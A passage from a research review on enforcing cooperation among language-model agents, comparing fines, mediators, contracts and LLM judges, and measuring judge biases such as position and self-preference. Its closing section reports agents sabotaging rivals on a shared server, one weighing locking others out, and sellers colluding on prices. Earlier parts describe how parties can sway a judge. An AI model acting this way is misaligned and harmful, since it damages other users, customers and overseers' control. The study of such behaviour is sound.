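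| Gupta and colleagues, rule-based agents | Peer | Punishment switched off | Cooperation fell |
| Madmoun and Lahlou | Peer | Talk or lessons | Effect of punishment not tested |
| Seyedin and colleagues, mixed groups | Manager | With and without an elected manager | Cooperation 9 to 19.5 points higher with a manager in groups with Qwen |
| *Institutional AI* | Outsider | Enforcement or a written prohibition | Less collusion with enforcement |

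Model size explains little of this pattern. Teo varied size within one family of models, and punishment affected contributions least in the smallest and largest models. Size may affect whom agents punish, since only the 32B model leaned towards punishing low contributors, but one model is too few to establish a trend. Reasoning ability does not explain the pattern either. OpenAI's reasoning models did badly in the public goods game, while DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, did best in the fishery.

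Wording is a more plausible explanation for the differing results. In Teo's games, renaming the sanction changed contributions by several tokens. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues described their game as a community project, free riding by o1-mini fell from 69.3% to 45.7% in a single run. The studies' instructions also differed in the goals they gave agents. Seyedin and colleagues told each agent to maximize its own earnings, as did Madmoun and Lahlou, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left the goal open. DeepSeek-V3 always contributed more than 5 tokens when the goal was open and peers could sanction it, but contributed nothing 36% of the time when told to maximize its earnings in a game without sanctions. Either the goal or the lack of sanctions could explain this difference.

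Punishment by managers and outsiders has had more encouraging results than punishment by peers, but no experiment kept the models, instructions and fines the same while changing only who punished. Peer punishment can work when agents can learn from it, as in the *Avalon-M1* training runs. Teo's agents had only ten rounds and may not have been warned that anyone could fine them. An operator who appoints an outside judge should therefore tell the agents in advance what the judge punishes and how heavily, because a fine cannot deter an agent that neither expects nor recognizes it.

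## Mediators and contracts compared with repetition and reputation

A third party can also restrain agents without fining them. A mediator chooses moves for the agents that delegate to it, while a contract transfers points between agents according to what each one does. Both change which move earns an agent the most points, so an agent that tries only to maximize its own score may choose to cooperate.

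### A mediator for the prisoner's dilemma

Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 again, and add a mediator with a published rule. If both players delegate, it cooperates for both. If only one delegates, it defects for that player. The table shows what a player earns from each option:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects | Other player delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
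| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Delegate** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If only one player delegates, the mediator defects for that player, who earns 3 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, the same as by defecting without the mediator. If both players delegate, each earns 2. A player who instead defected without the mediator would earn only 1, because the mediator would defect for the other player. Delegating therefore never earns less than moving alone and sometimes earns more, which game theorists call weak dominance. A player has to trust the mediator to follow its rule but does not have to trust the other player.

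The mediator would fail if it cooperated when only one player delegated. The other player could then earn 3 by defecting, and defecting would again be the best choice whatever the other side did.

### A contract for the same game

Suppose instead that both players sign a contract under which anyone who cooperates receives 2 points from the other player. The payoffs become:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
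|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Defect** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Two cooperators pay each other 2 points, so the payments cancel. When a cooperator meets a defector, the defector pays it 2 points, which raises the cooperator's score from 0 to 2 and lowers the defector's from 3 to 1. Cooperating now earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does. As in the deterrence condition for fines, cooperating becomes the better choice when the payment exceeds the gain from defecting, which is 1 point in the original game.

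The payment must be at least as large as the fine needed under a judge with the same error rates. If whoever runs the contract recognizes 90% of cooperative moves but mistakes 20% of defections for cooperation, that minimum is 1.43 points. Mistaken fines take points from innocent agents, but two cooperators under the contract lose nothing on average because each misses a payment as often as the other does.

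### The theorem and its limits

Tewolde and colleagues prove a general version of these results for any game in which all players move once, at the same time. If the game has a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing only its own move, and another outcome gives every player a higher payoff, then the players can get those higher payoffs in equilibrium with a mediator or a contract. They can also do so by playing repeatedly with the same partners, or with changing partners whose histories they can see, as long as another round is likely enough. In each case the equilibrium is subgame perfect, meaning that no player would gain by changing its plan at any point in the game, even at points that equilibrium play never reaches.

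In each part of the proof, everyone follows a plan that leads to the better outcome and returns to the old equilibrium if the plan breaks down. With repetition, players cooperate until somebody defects and then defect forever. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector gains 1 point at once and loses 1 in every later round. If each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another, a player can expect four more rounds, so defecting gains 1 point but loses 4 on average. The plan works whenever the chance of another round is at least 50%.

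With reputation, agents follow a norm like Simple Standing, which excuses defecting against a partner in bad standing. To apply it, they must know whom their partner defected against and whether that agent was in good standing. With a mediator or a contract, agents propose a suitable one, approve only suitable proposals, and play the old equilibrium if any other proposal wins. A suitable contract pays cooperators enough to make cooperating the best move whatever others do.

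However, as in Milgrom and colleagues' model of trade, universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four arrangements. An agent that expects its partner to defect earns 1 point whether it defects or delegates, so it has no reason to switch, and it gains nothing by signing a contract that its partner will reject. Mediators and contracts still make it safer to try cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, because a lone delegator or signatory loses nothing, whereas an agent that starts a repeated game by cooperating with a defector loses a point.

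### Mediators among reinforcement learners

*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) had already tested such arrangements with agents that learn from reward. It compared two mediators in Cleanup, a game in which agents gain nothing directly by cleaning. Both mediators used a cooperative policy if both agents delegated. If only one did, the Pareto mediator let both agents act as they would have without it, while the punishing mediator tried to minimize the other agent's reward. Agents learned to delegate to the Pareto mediator every time but never learned to delegate to the punishing one. When an agent tried the punishing mediator, the other usually had not delegated, and both then earned little.

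A mediator trained only to maximize the group's total reward can also fail. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that agents might refuse to commit to such a mediator, because its goal differed from theirs or because they could exploit agents that had committed.

Contracts have a similar consent problem. In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), agents could propose payments that depended on the situation and on what each agent did, and any agent could veto them. The veto protects agents from bad terms, but good ones can take a lot of work to write. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) notes that paying for individual actions requires an agent to specify a transfer for every combination of actions in every situation.

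### Six models in four dilemmas

Language models can read the rules of any of these arrangements, so Tewolde and colleagues could compare them all using the same agents. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They told every agent to maximize its own points and tried every combination of models three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in total.

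The games included the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both earn that number. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number earns that number plus 2, and the other earns the lower number minus 2. Each player gains by naming one less than the other, until both name 2 and earn 2 instead of 5. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. If the first invests and the second shares, both earn 10. If the first invests and the second keeps the returns, the second earns 20 and the first earns nothing. If the first doesn't invest and the second chooses not to share, each earns 4.

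Each agent first proposed a mediator or a contract. The agents then voted for every proposal they approved of, and the one with the most votes took effect, with ties broken at random. In games with a mediator, each agent could delegate its move to the mediator or choose its own. A contract applied only if every agent signed it.

In repeated games, agents had an 80% chance of another round and saw the last three rounds. In the reputation games they met new partners each round. One version showed the partner's recent moves, and a more detailed version added the histories of the partner's earlier partners. The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what agents earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates:

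| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, partner's moves | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, detailed | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

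Without any mechanism, every model except GPT-4o nearly always defected. Contracts did best on average, but their lead over mediation came almost entirely from the public goods game. In the prisoner's dilemma, repetition did nearly as well as either.

Repetition's high score in the trust game shows that investment was common, but it is weak evidence that the players divided the returns fairly. If the first player invests, the two players earn 20 points between them whether or not the second shares.

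Contracts also divided the gains unevenly. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned from full cooperation, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues note that Claude was sometimes too nice under contracts. In the public goods game it averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, although this figure varied greatly between repetitions. An operator who looks only at total payoff could miss that one agent is losing out while the others benefit from cooperation.

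### Selection of better-paid models

Users might respond to such results by switching to models that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution. All six models started with equal shares of a population. At each step, a model's share grew if it earned more than average against the current mix and shrank if it earned less. After 1,000 steps, the average payoff reached 0.99 under repetition and 1.00 under both mediation and contracts. Without a mechanism, the average payoff fell from 0.07 to 0.02. Tewolde and colleagues could not run this simulation for reputation, where the models change partners every round.

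Selection has opposite effects because the arrangements change which models earn most. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o sometimes cooperated, and the other models profited from its cooperation until it disappeared. With a mediator, GPT-4o often lost points by failing to delegate. It sometimes identified delegating as the best option but still randomized its choice to stay unpredictable. As such models disappeared, the remaining agents met more partners that delegated, and all of them earned more.

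During the simulation, only each model's share of the population changed, and no model learned anything. The final scores therefore describe a population from which the less successful models have largely vanished. The original averages are a better guide for an operator who has to accept whatever agents other people send. None of the six models was built to attack these arrangements, and selection would also favour a model that found a profitable way to exploit a mediator.

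### Good proposals and their acceptance

Agents usually designed workable mediators. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, delegating was a Nash equilibrium under 80–89% of the proposed mediators. The rate was about 22% lower in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, partly because GPT-4o made weak proposals.

In the traveler's dilemma, no fixed move by the mediator suits a lone delegator, because the best number is 4 against a player who names 5 but 2 against one who names 3. No mediator can therefore make delegating weakly dominant, although delegating can still be the best response to another player who delegates. The trust game has the same limitation. An investor whose partner would share anyway earns 10 by investing without the mediator, but only 6 through a mediator that defects for lone delegators.

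In the public goods game, 94% of contract proposals made cooperating at least weakly dominant, compared with 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. Contracts for the trust game were harder to write. Claude succeeded 83% of the time, and the other models between 50% and 67%.

One good proposal was often enough, because agents tended to recognize it. In most games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70–90% of the time. Once a contract had won, all players signed it even more often. GPT-4o and Qwen did not consistently delegate to the winning mediator, and Tewolde and colleagues think this is why contracts did better before selection. The vote helped agents settle on one proposal, so an operator who leaves several competing mediators in place may get worse results.

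### Why reputation worked poorly

Agents did not reward good behavior, although reputation should have worked according to the theorem. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history, and they defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had defected. Most models other than Gemini also defected 50–100% of the time in the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma.

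The extra history in the detailed version lowered payoffs, even though the theorem's proof relies on it. In the prompts, each partner's record contained the records of its earlier partners, nested several levels deep, and models may have found this hard to use. Shorter histories worked better in some prisoner's dilemma tests.

A simple score may be easier to act on. In *SODE* (2026), models saw an opponent's public score and generally cooperated more when it was higher. Reasoning models responded more strongly than instruction-tuned models. This suggests that language models can use reputation when somebody summarizes it, but the summary has to be fair.

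### What if nobody enforces the promise?

In CoopEval, the software always carries out the mediator's move and the contract's payments. Promises between real agents may not be enforced. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), Wyse, Bustos and colleagues measured how often models fail to keep unenforced promises. Two copies of a model crossed a board of red and blue squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each move. Each player started with chips of mostly one colour, so it often needed the other to pay for a square. Without a contract, players failed to make 32% of the payments they had promised. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Not every failure was deliberate, because some players ran out of chips.

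Wyse and colleagues then let players negotiate contracts before moving. With a coded contract, a program transferred the promised chips automatically. With a natural-language contract, a judge model read the negotiation at each turn and decided whether it covered the move. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a coded contract and only 46% with a natural-language one. Players with natural-language contracts made fewer further trades, often because they thought the contract already covered what they needed. The judge was highly accurate, so misjudgments do not seem to be the cause of the lower rate.

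Enforcement cannot help an agent keep a promise it could never have kept. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies language-model agents that promise things their deployment does not enable them to do. The coded contract penalized such promises heavily, since a player that could not supply a chip it owed scored zero for the whole game.

Contracts also require someone to observe what each agent did. A mediator needs less information, because it makes the moves itself and only has to know who delegated. But agents must be able to trust the mediator, and *Conditional Recall* (2025) warns that mediators may behave strategically. CoopEval avoids this problem because its mediator follows a published rule exactly.

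Agents also need something to pay with. An agent told to rewrite a server in Go cannot transfer part of its success to a rival working in Rust, although their users could pay each other. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026) describes a mediator that recommends moves and sets payments, with legal enforcement making both into binding offers. This gives a stronger equilibrium than payments alone, but only where such enforcement exists.

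Better enforcement is not always desirable, because firms could also use a binding contract to collude. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge the risk of collusion.

### A market with mediators and judges

CoopEval did not include a judge who punishes, so it cannot show whether mediators and contracts work better than fines. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, made that comparison in a simulated market. Eighteen copies of DeepSeek-V3 bartered three goods for 200 rounds. Each could produce only one good and needed the other two, and each could take a partner's goods without delivering its own. Programs that always cheated joined in three waves, reaching 16 by the end. The table shows what honest agents earned on average:

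| Arrangement | Rounds 1–50, no added cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 407 | 1556 |
| Agents choose whom to trade with | 339 | 336 | 1352 |
| Automatic regulator | 318 | 319 | 1288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1130 |
| Reputation score | 283 | 256 | 1105 |
| Judge who hears complaints | 206 | 189 | 852 |
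| Fines by peers | 189 | 160 | 685 |

The mediator worked like an escrow service. If both traders delegated to it, it exchanged the goods and neither could cheat. Contracts did much worse than in CoopEval, probably because agents had to negotiate them for individual trades instead of once for the whole game. Agents completed 2,717 trades under contracts, compared with 12,563 when they could only send messages. All the agents remembered their past partners, so even the messages-only market had some of the benefits of repetition.

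The regulator monitored everyone and issued warnings, then rising fines, then a three-round suspension. It acted against frequent cheats but also against agents that produced or traded too little. The other judge acted only on complaints. A victim lost 1 point for filing a complaint. If the accused was found guilty, it lost 5 points and the victim received 3. Ng and Shen think that the fee and the penalty for false complaints discouraged victims from filing. This explanation is not fully convincing, because a victim with a valid complaint gained 2 points overall and the judge checked the complaint against a public record. Honest agents were also far behind before the first cheats joined, so a failure to deter those cheats cannot explain most of the gap. The extra options may have distracted the agents, or the result may have been due to chance.

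The differences between arrangements may well be due to chance, because Ng and Shen ran each one only once, with one model. When they replaced the cheats in the mediated market with language models told to sabotage it, honest agents earned 1773 points, 217 more than before. Ng and Shen attribute this gain to the saboteurs adding trade, but it could also reflect ordinary variation between runs. The regulator beat the market with messages by only 79 points. A later version of the saboteurs reduced earnings by 13.3%, partly by citing real trades and adding accusations about motives that nobody could check. The mediator did not have to judge such accusations, but a judge who hears complaints might have to.

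## Tests of whether a language model judges fairly

An operator who wants a judge to hear complaints between AI agents would probably use a language model, which can read far more disputes than a person can. Researchers already use language models as judges, mostly to decide which of several AI-written answers is best. They test these judges in four main ways:

1. Swap the order in which the judge reads the submissions.
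2. Hide the authors' names, or exchange them.
3. Make a submission longer or change its tone while keeping its content the same.
4. Compare the verdicts with known answers.

The first three tests check whether something irrelevant changes the verdict, so running them doesn't require knowing which verdict is right. But a judge that called every case a tie would pass all three, and only the fourth test shows whether a judge gets cases right. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) excluded the model Falcon 40B partly because it declared a tie in 88.5% of its judgments.

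### The advantage of going first

Awuni and colleagues asked judges from four families of older open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) to compare pairs of answers, showing them each pair in both orders. The judges gave a different verdict after the swap in 55.4% of cases, ranging from 42.1% for Qwen to 78.8% for Gemma.

Random error cannot explain Gemma's rate. Suppose that a judge prefers one answer but picks it only with probability *p* each time. Its two verdicts then differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 50%. Now suppose that the judge ignores content and picks whichever answer comes first with probability *q*. It names different winners whenever it picks the same position twice, which has probability

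*q*² + (1 − *q*)²

Gemma's 78.8% corresponds to a *q* of about 0.88. If Gemma arbitrated disputes this way, the agent whose account came first would win nearly nine times in ten, regardless of what that agent had done.

The usual remedy is to ask for a verdict in both orders and treat a reversal as a tie. This cancels the advantage of going first, but it would leave most of Gemma's cases undecided.

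### Judges who debate and judges who review

An operator might use several judges in the hope that they correct each other's biases. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a separate study from the Hunger Game Debate, tested two ways of combining judges. In the debate arrangement, one model scored two answers, a critic responded, and the first model kept or revised its scores, for up to three rounds. In the other, a meta-judge read the verdicts of several judges that had worked independently, then selected one verdict or wrote its own.

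They measured consistency, the share of verdicts that stayed the same after one of four changes. They swapped the order of the two answers (position bias), lengthened one answer (verbosity bias), added a statement that most people preferred one of them (bandwagon bias), or told the judge to reason through the task before reading the answers (chain-of-thought bias). The table shows DeepSeek-V3's consistency on 480 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. The critic was another copy of DeepSeek-V3. The last column shows the results when the critic wrote its own verdict after reading four others.

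| Change | Judging alone | After one round of debate | After three rounds | As meta-judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped | 82.1% | 71.5% | 71.7% | 82.5% |
| One answer lengthened | 74.6% | 68.7% | 70.4% | 76.5% |
| Majority opinion added | 74.8% | 72.1% | 71.9% | 73.3% |
| Reasoning first | 88.3% | 75.8% | 71.7% | 87.3% |

Debate lowered consistency for every pairing of judge and critic, mostly in the first round, and further rounds did not restore it. This was probably because the critic was told to disagree. Even a judge whose first verdict was sound heard an argument against it, and could change that verdict in one version of a case but not in the other. A meta-judge faced no such pressure, and the other judges' errors could partly cancel out. Its consistency was usually within about two percentage points of a single judge's, and when it had enough verdicts to read, it was sometimes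 less affected by order.

The consistency rate counts every change of verdict, including changes against the expected bias. Debate may therefore have made the judges more erratic rather than more biased. Erratic verdicts would still be a problem for the parties to a dispute, but they would need a different remedy from bias.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues also tried a critic debiased with PINE, a method that changes how a model represents position in its input so that the order of the answers no longer affects it. These are the consistency rates after the answers are swapped, with three rounds of debate in the last two columns. CALM-Alignment is a set of 439 pairs of answers in which people had chosen the better one.

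| Judge and question set | Judging alone | Debating a copy of itself | Debating the debiased critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, MT-Bench | 79.3% | 64.8% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, CALM-Alignment | 79.3% | 69.2% | 81.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MT-Bench | 81.4% | 72.7% | 82.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, CALM-Alignment | 82.3% | 69.0% | 78.8% |

The debiased critic prevented most of the harm from debate, but it gained at most four points over a judge working alone and in one case did worse. It also ran on a different model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, which may explain part of the benefit. Elsewhere, the choice of critic mattered a great deal, with one judge's consistency falling by 1.8 points in its first round against Llama and by 17.8 against DeepSeek-V3. Adding the debiased model's verdict to those a meta-judge read made little difference, and PINE addresses only position bias.

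### How parties can sway a judge

Agents can exploit these weaknesses to win. In the CALM-Alignment pairs, Ma, Zhang and colleagues always lengthened the answer that people had rejected. This changed 21% to 28% of verdicts by judges working alone, depending on the model. Adding a statement about what most people preferred changed 23% to 31%. Some of these verdicts might have changed anyway if the judge had decided the same case again, so the figures are probably upper limits on the effect of wording.

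Newer judges still favour longer answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, and then had each model rank all eight answers. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after allowing for which model wrote it. In conversations with a simulated patient, the gain was between 1.66 and 3 places. Longer answers can contain more useful information, so part of this preference may be justified. But Ansari and colleagues also describe an experiment by other researchers in which long responses scored well even when paired with unrelated questions. An agent accused of sabotage could probably help its case by submitting a long defence.

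### Favouring one's own work

The biased judge in the Hunger Game Debate had a favourite because its instructions named one. Model judges can also be biased without such instructions, and may favour their own work. To measure this self-preference, researchers have to separate it from quality, since a judge that ranks its own answer first may have written the best one.

Ansari and colleagues did this by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. The last column shows how many places higher a judge ranked its own answer than the other seven judges did. The answers were anonymous.

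| Model | Average rank from all eight judges | Places added by its own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 2.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 0.32 |

Every judge favoured itself, by 1.22 places on average. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but most of that high ranking was deserved, because the other judges also put its answer first. In the conversations, the average self-favouring fell to between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

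This method treats the other judges' average as the standard, but that average could be wrong. The doctors' review of the answers was still incomplete, so nobody can yet say whether GPT-5.6 Sol overrated its own answers or the other judges underrated them. A model may also sincerely approve of its own answer because it wrote what it considers a good one, though a rival would have reason to object either way.

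Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. They asked judges whether code passed particular tests, which a program could check. For code that had failed, they divided the rate at which a judge wrongly said its own code had passed by the same rate for code from unrelated models. Without self-preference, the ratio is 1. It was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5.97 for GPT-oss-120B and 20.15 for GPT-5.

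GPT-5 was nevertheless the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. High overall accuracy can therefore hide serious favouritism if most of a judge's few mistakes are in its own favour. One likely cause is that a model which misunderstood a problem when writing the code will misunderstand it again when judging. When the judges instead checked simple instructions, such as a ban on commas, only two of the twelve showed a statistically clear preference for their own work, and GPT-5 was not one of them.

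Language models can favour answers from other models in their own family. Awuni and colleagues never let a model judge its own answers, but judges still gave their own family 6.7 percentage points more support than judges from other families gave it. When they compared how one judge treated different families, Qwen seemed strongly biased and Yi almost unbiased, because Qwen wrote better answers. Comparing different judges on the same family's answers corrected for this and put the bias at 7.6 points for both.

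Familiarity may explain some of this favouritism. Text from a judge's own model family was about twice as predictable to it, per word, as text from other families. Controlling for predictability reduced the statistical effect of family by 61%, although this does not prove that predictability caused the favouritism.

Other studies have found little or no self-preference. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that Gemma and Llama judges slightly favoured their own model families, while a Qwen judge was slightly harsher on its own. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) looked at three families and found no measurable family preference in any of them.

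In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the influence of writing style by having ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then scored one another's choices from 1 to 7. Their tastes were recognizable, since a simple classifier could correctly identify half the time which of the ten had made a selection. Yet self-preference was almost exactly zero once Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. This result leaves out two judges that barely distinguished between selections (at least 81% of their ratings on each criterion fell on two adjacent scores).

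Self-preference may therefore depend mainly on how a text is written. If so, a judge that reads a bare record of actions should be less partial than one that reads each agent's own account. But the favour in Pombal and colleagues' coding results may have come from shared mistakes, which a bare record would not remove.

### Names, criteria and mixed panels

Hiding names, the most obvious remedy, did not reduce self-preference when Ansari and colleagues tested it on 200 questions. Self-preference was slightly higher with names hidden (1.24 places) than with names shown (1.15). The judges evidently responded to something in the answers themselves.

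Labels can still affect scores. Chae and colleagues told judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", regardless of who had made it. Selections labeled as the judge's own scored about 0.4 points higher on the seven-point scale, and all ten judges showed this tendency. Ansari and colleagues used product names instead, and a model may not recognize its own product name as referring to itself. An operator should therefore hide authorship, especially any hint that the judge is a party to the case, but should not expect this to remove self-preference.

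Giving judges fixed criteria has not removed self-preference either. Ansari and colleagues' judges normally scored answers on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. Without these criteria, self-preference was 1.26 places, almost the same as with them. In Pombal and colleagues' coding test, most judges favoured themselves even though the criteria were completely objective. Self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers directly than when they assessed each one separately, which is awkward for arbitration because two parties usually appear against each other.

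Panels with judges from different model families have done better. When Pombal and colleagues combined judges from five families by majority vote, self-preference fell and accuracy stayed the same or rose, but some bias remained. They attribute the improvement mainly to including good judges and only secondarily to the variety of families. Awuni and colleagues found that when one judge shared a family with one of the candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel. The simplest precaution is to exclude any judge related to either party, as courts do with human judges. That could be difficult if most agents run on models from a few developers.

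### The tone of a verdict

A fair verdict may still fail if the agents refuse to accept it. In *Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Binkyte (2025) examined whether agents respond to how a decision is delivered. Interactional fairness, a concept from organizational psychology, covers respectful treatment and adequate explanation rather than the fairness of the outcome or the procedure.

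In this pilot study, one GPT-4 agent proposed how to divide ten tokens and another accepted or rejected the proposal. Binkyte varied the proposer's tone, the quality of its justification, the division itself, and whether the agents were working together or competing. Each of the 24 combinations ran five times. The table shows how many of the five proposals for an equal split the second agent accepted:

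| Tone and justification | Working together | Competing |
|---|---|---|
| Respectful, clear | 5 | 5 |
| Respectful, vague | 5 | 5 |
| Dismissive, clear | 3 | 3 |
| Dismissive, vague | 5 | 2 |

Agents accepted all 20 respectful proposals for an equal split but only 13 of 20 dismissive proposals for the same split. They accepted a 6–4 split only when the agents were working together and the proposal was both respectful and well explained, and then in three of five runs. They always rejected a 7–3 split, however it was proposed.

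Binkyte concludes that tone matters more when agents work together and explanation more when they compete. The acceptance rates hardly support the claim about explanation. Among competing agents, adding a clear justification led to one more acceptance when the tone was dismissive and no more when it was respectful. When agents were working together, a dismissive proposer did worse with a justification than without one. In one of the rejected proposals, the justification claimed that the proposer's own tasks were the most critical, so the explanation itself may have contributed to the rejection.

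The second agent was also instructed to assess how clear the justification was and how respectful the tone was. It may have rejected rude proposals because of those instructions, and an agent instructed only to maximize its tokens might have accepted every equal split. The example prompt Binkyte published doesn't mention any loss from refusing, so the agent may have assumed it would lose nothing by rejecting a fair offer.

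The pilot is only weak evidence about compliance, because a judge's verdict differs from a rival's offer. It does suggest that some agents might resist a correct ruling that sounds contemptuous. This risk matters most for a judge that relies on consent, like the private judge in Milgrom and colleagues' model of trade, and less where the operator controls the agents' accounts. In either case, polite wording with specific reasons takes little effort, and the losing agent can check those reasons if it wants to appeal.

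### Establishing who harmed whom

Nearly all of these tests have the model judge which text is better. The model is given everything it needs, and the answer is partly a matter of taste. In a study by Awuni and colleagues, two trained people compared 400 pairs of answers and agreed on only 66.5% of them. An arbitrator, by contrast, has to settle questions of fact, and the evidence may be missing or forged.

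Suppose an agent rewriting a server in Go finds that its program has stopped, and it blames a rival working in Rust. The log records a shutdown command from the rival's account. As in the fishery, another program may have used that account, or a human may have authorized the command. The judge also has to work out whether the command stopped the Go program, which may have crashed a second earlier through its own error.

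A judge could rank essays very well and still get any of this wrong. Pombal and colleagues' coding test comes closer to testing this, because a program either passes a test or fails it, but the judge always knew which program it was examining. The contract judge in Wyse and colleagues' board game was highly accurate, but the game's software identified who had made each move, so the judge only had to interpret the agreement.

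An experimenter can test whether a judge assigns fault correctly by planting a known offence in a log and asking the judge who committed it. Some logs should contain only accidents, because a judge that always names a culprit would otherwise look better than it is. Others should contain forged entries and false accusations. The experimenter can also swap the agents' names or put the accused agent's statement first, which would show whether the biases found when models judge writing also affect how they judge fault.

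The deterrence condition needs separate rates of blame for guilty and innocent agents, so a single accuracy figure is not enough to set a fine. For example, a judge might name the culprit in a group of five agents 60% of the time. If it otherwise picks one of the other four at random, each innocent agent takes the blame in 10% of cases. If its mistakes always fall on the same agent, that agent takes the blame in 40% of cases and the other three never do.

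An operator can make judging easier by giving the language model less to decide. If each agent has to sign its commands with a key that no other program can use, ordinary software can establish which agent issued them. The model then only has to decide whether that agent broke a rule, and it can work from a standard record of events. Such a record would also hide the agents' writing styles and give them less room to influence the judge with long or flattering statements.

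## Conflict among AI agents in shared environments

### Three agents and one server

Agents with real tools can hurt each other in more ways than players in a public goods game can. For its experiment with the server program, Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model a computer each and access to a fourth, where the program ran. Each agent had orders to rewrite the program from Python into a different language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, for four hours each time, and provided no judge.

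Whichever model they ran, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and responded with increasingly aggressive sabotage. One agent running Mythos Preview considered locking the others out. It noted that this could harm real colleagues, but also thought that an endless series of competing deployments would leave the server unusable. A police officer might reason the same way, but this agent was one of the competitors and would have won by locking the others out.

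The models differed greatly in how their fights ended. With Mythos 5, about 118 of 120 runs (98%) ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours, some after all but one agent had given up.

The gap between Mythos 5 and the older models is too large to be due to chance, given 120 runs per model. But some of the Mythos models' truces came only after one agent had locked the others out. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks don't necessarily coordinate better, and can take forceful action sooner.

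In many of the successful truces, the agents worked out that their rivals were following conflicting orders. They apologized in messages or files, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene. Even agents that made peace by themselves often asked a third party to settle the conflict between their orders.

These truces were also between copies of one model, which tend to make the same choices. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of a software project. This similarity might help agents reach a truce, because each can guess what the others would accept. But it can also make things worse. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time. Agents from several developers could reach truces at a quite different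 rate.

A truce can also harm outsiders. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price, and told each to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched one another's prices through the public listings. A judge who acts only on complaints would have received none, because the customers who paid more were not participants.

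### The contests that agents invented

In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents settled the matter with a tournament that compared the server's performance in each language. The agents working in Go and TypeScript lost, accepted the result and handed the code to the agent working in Rust.

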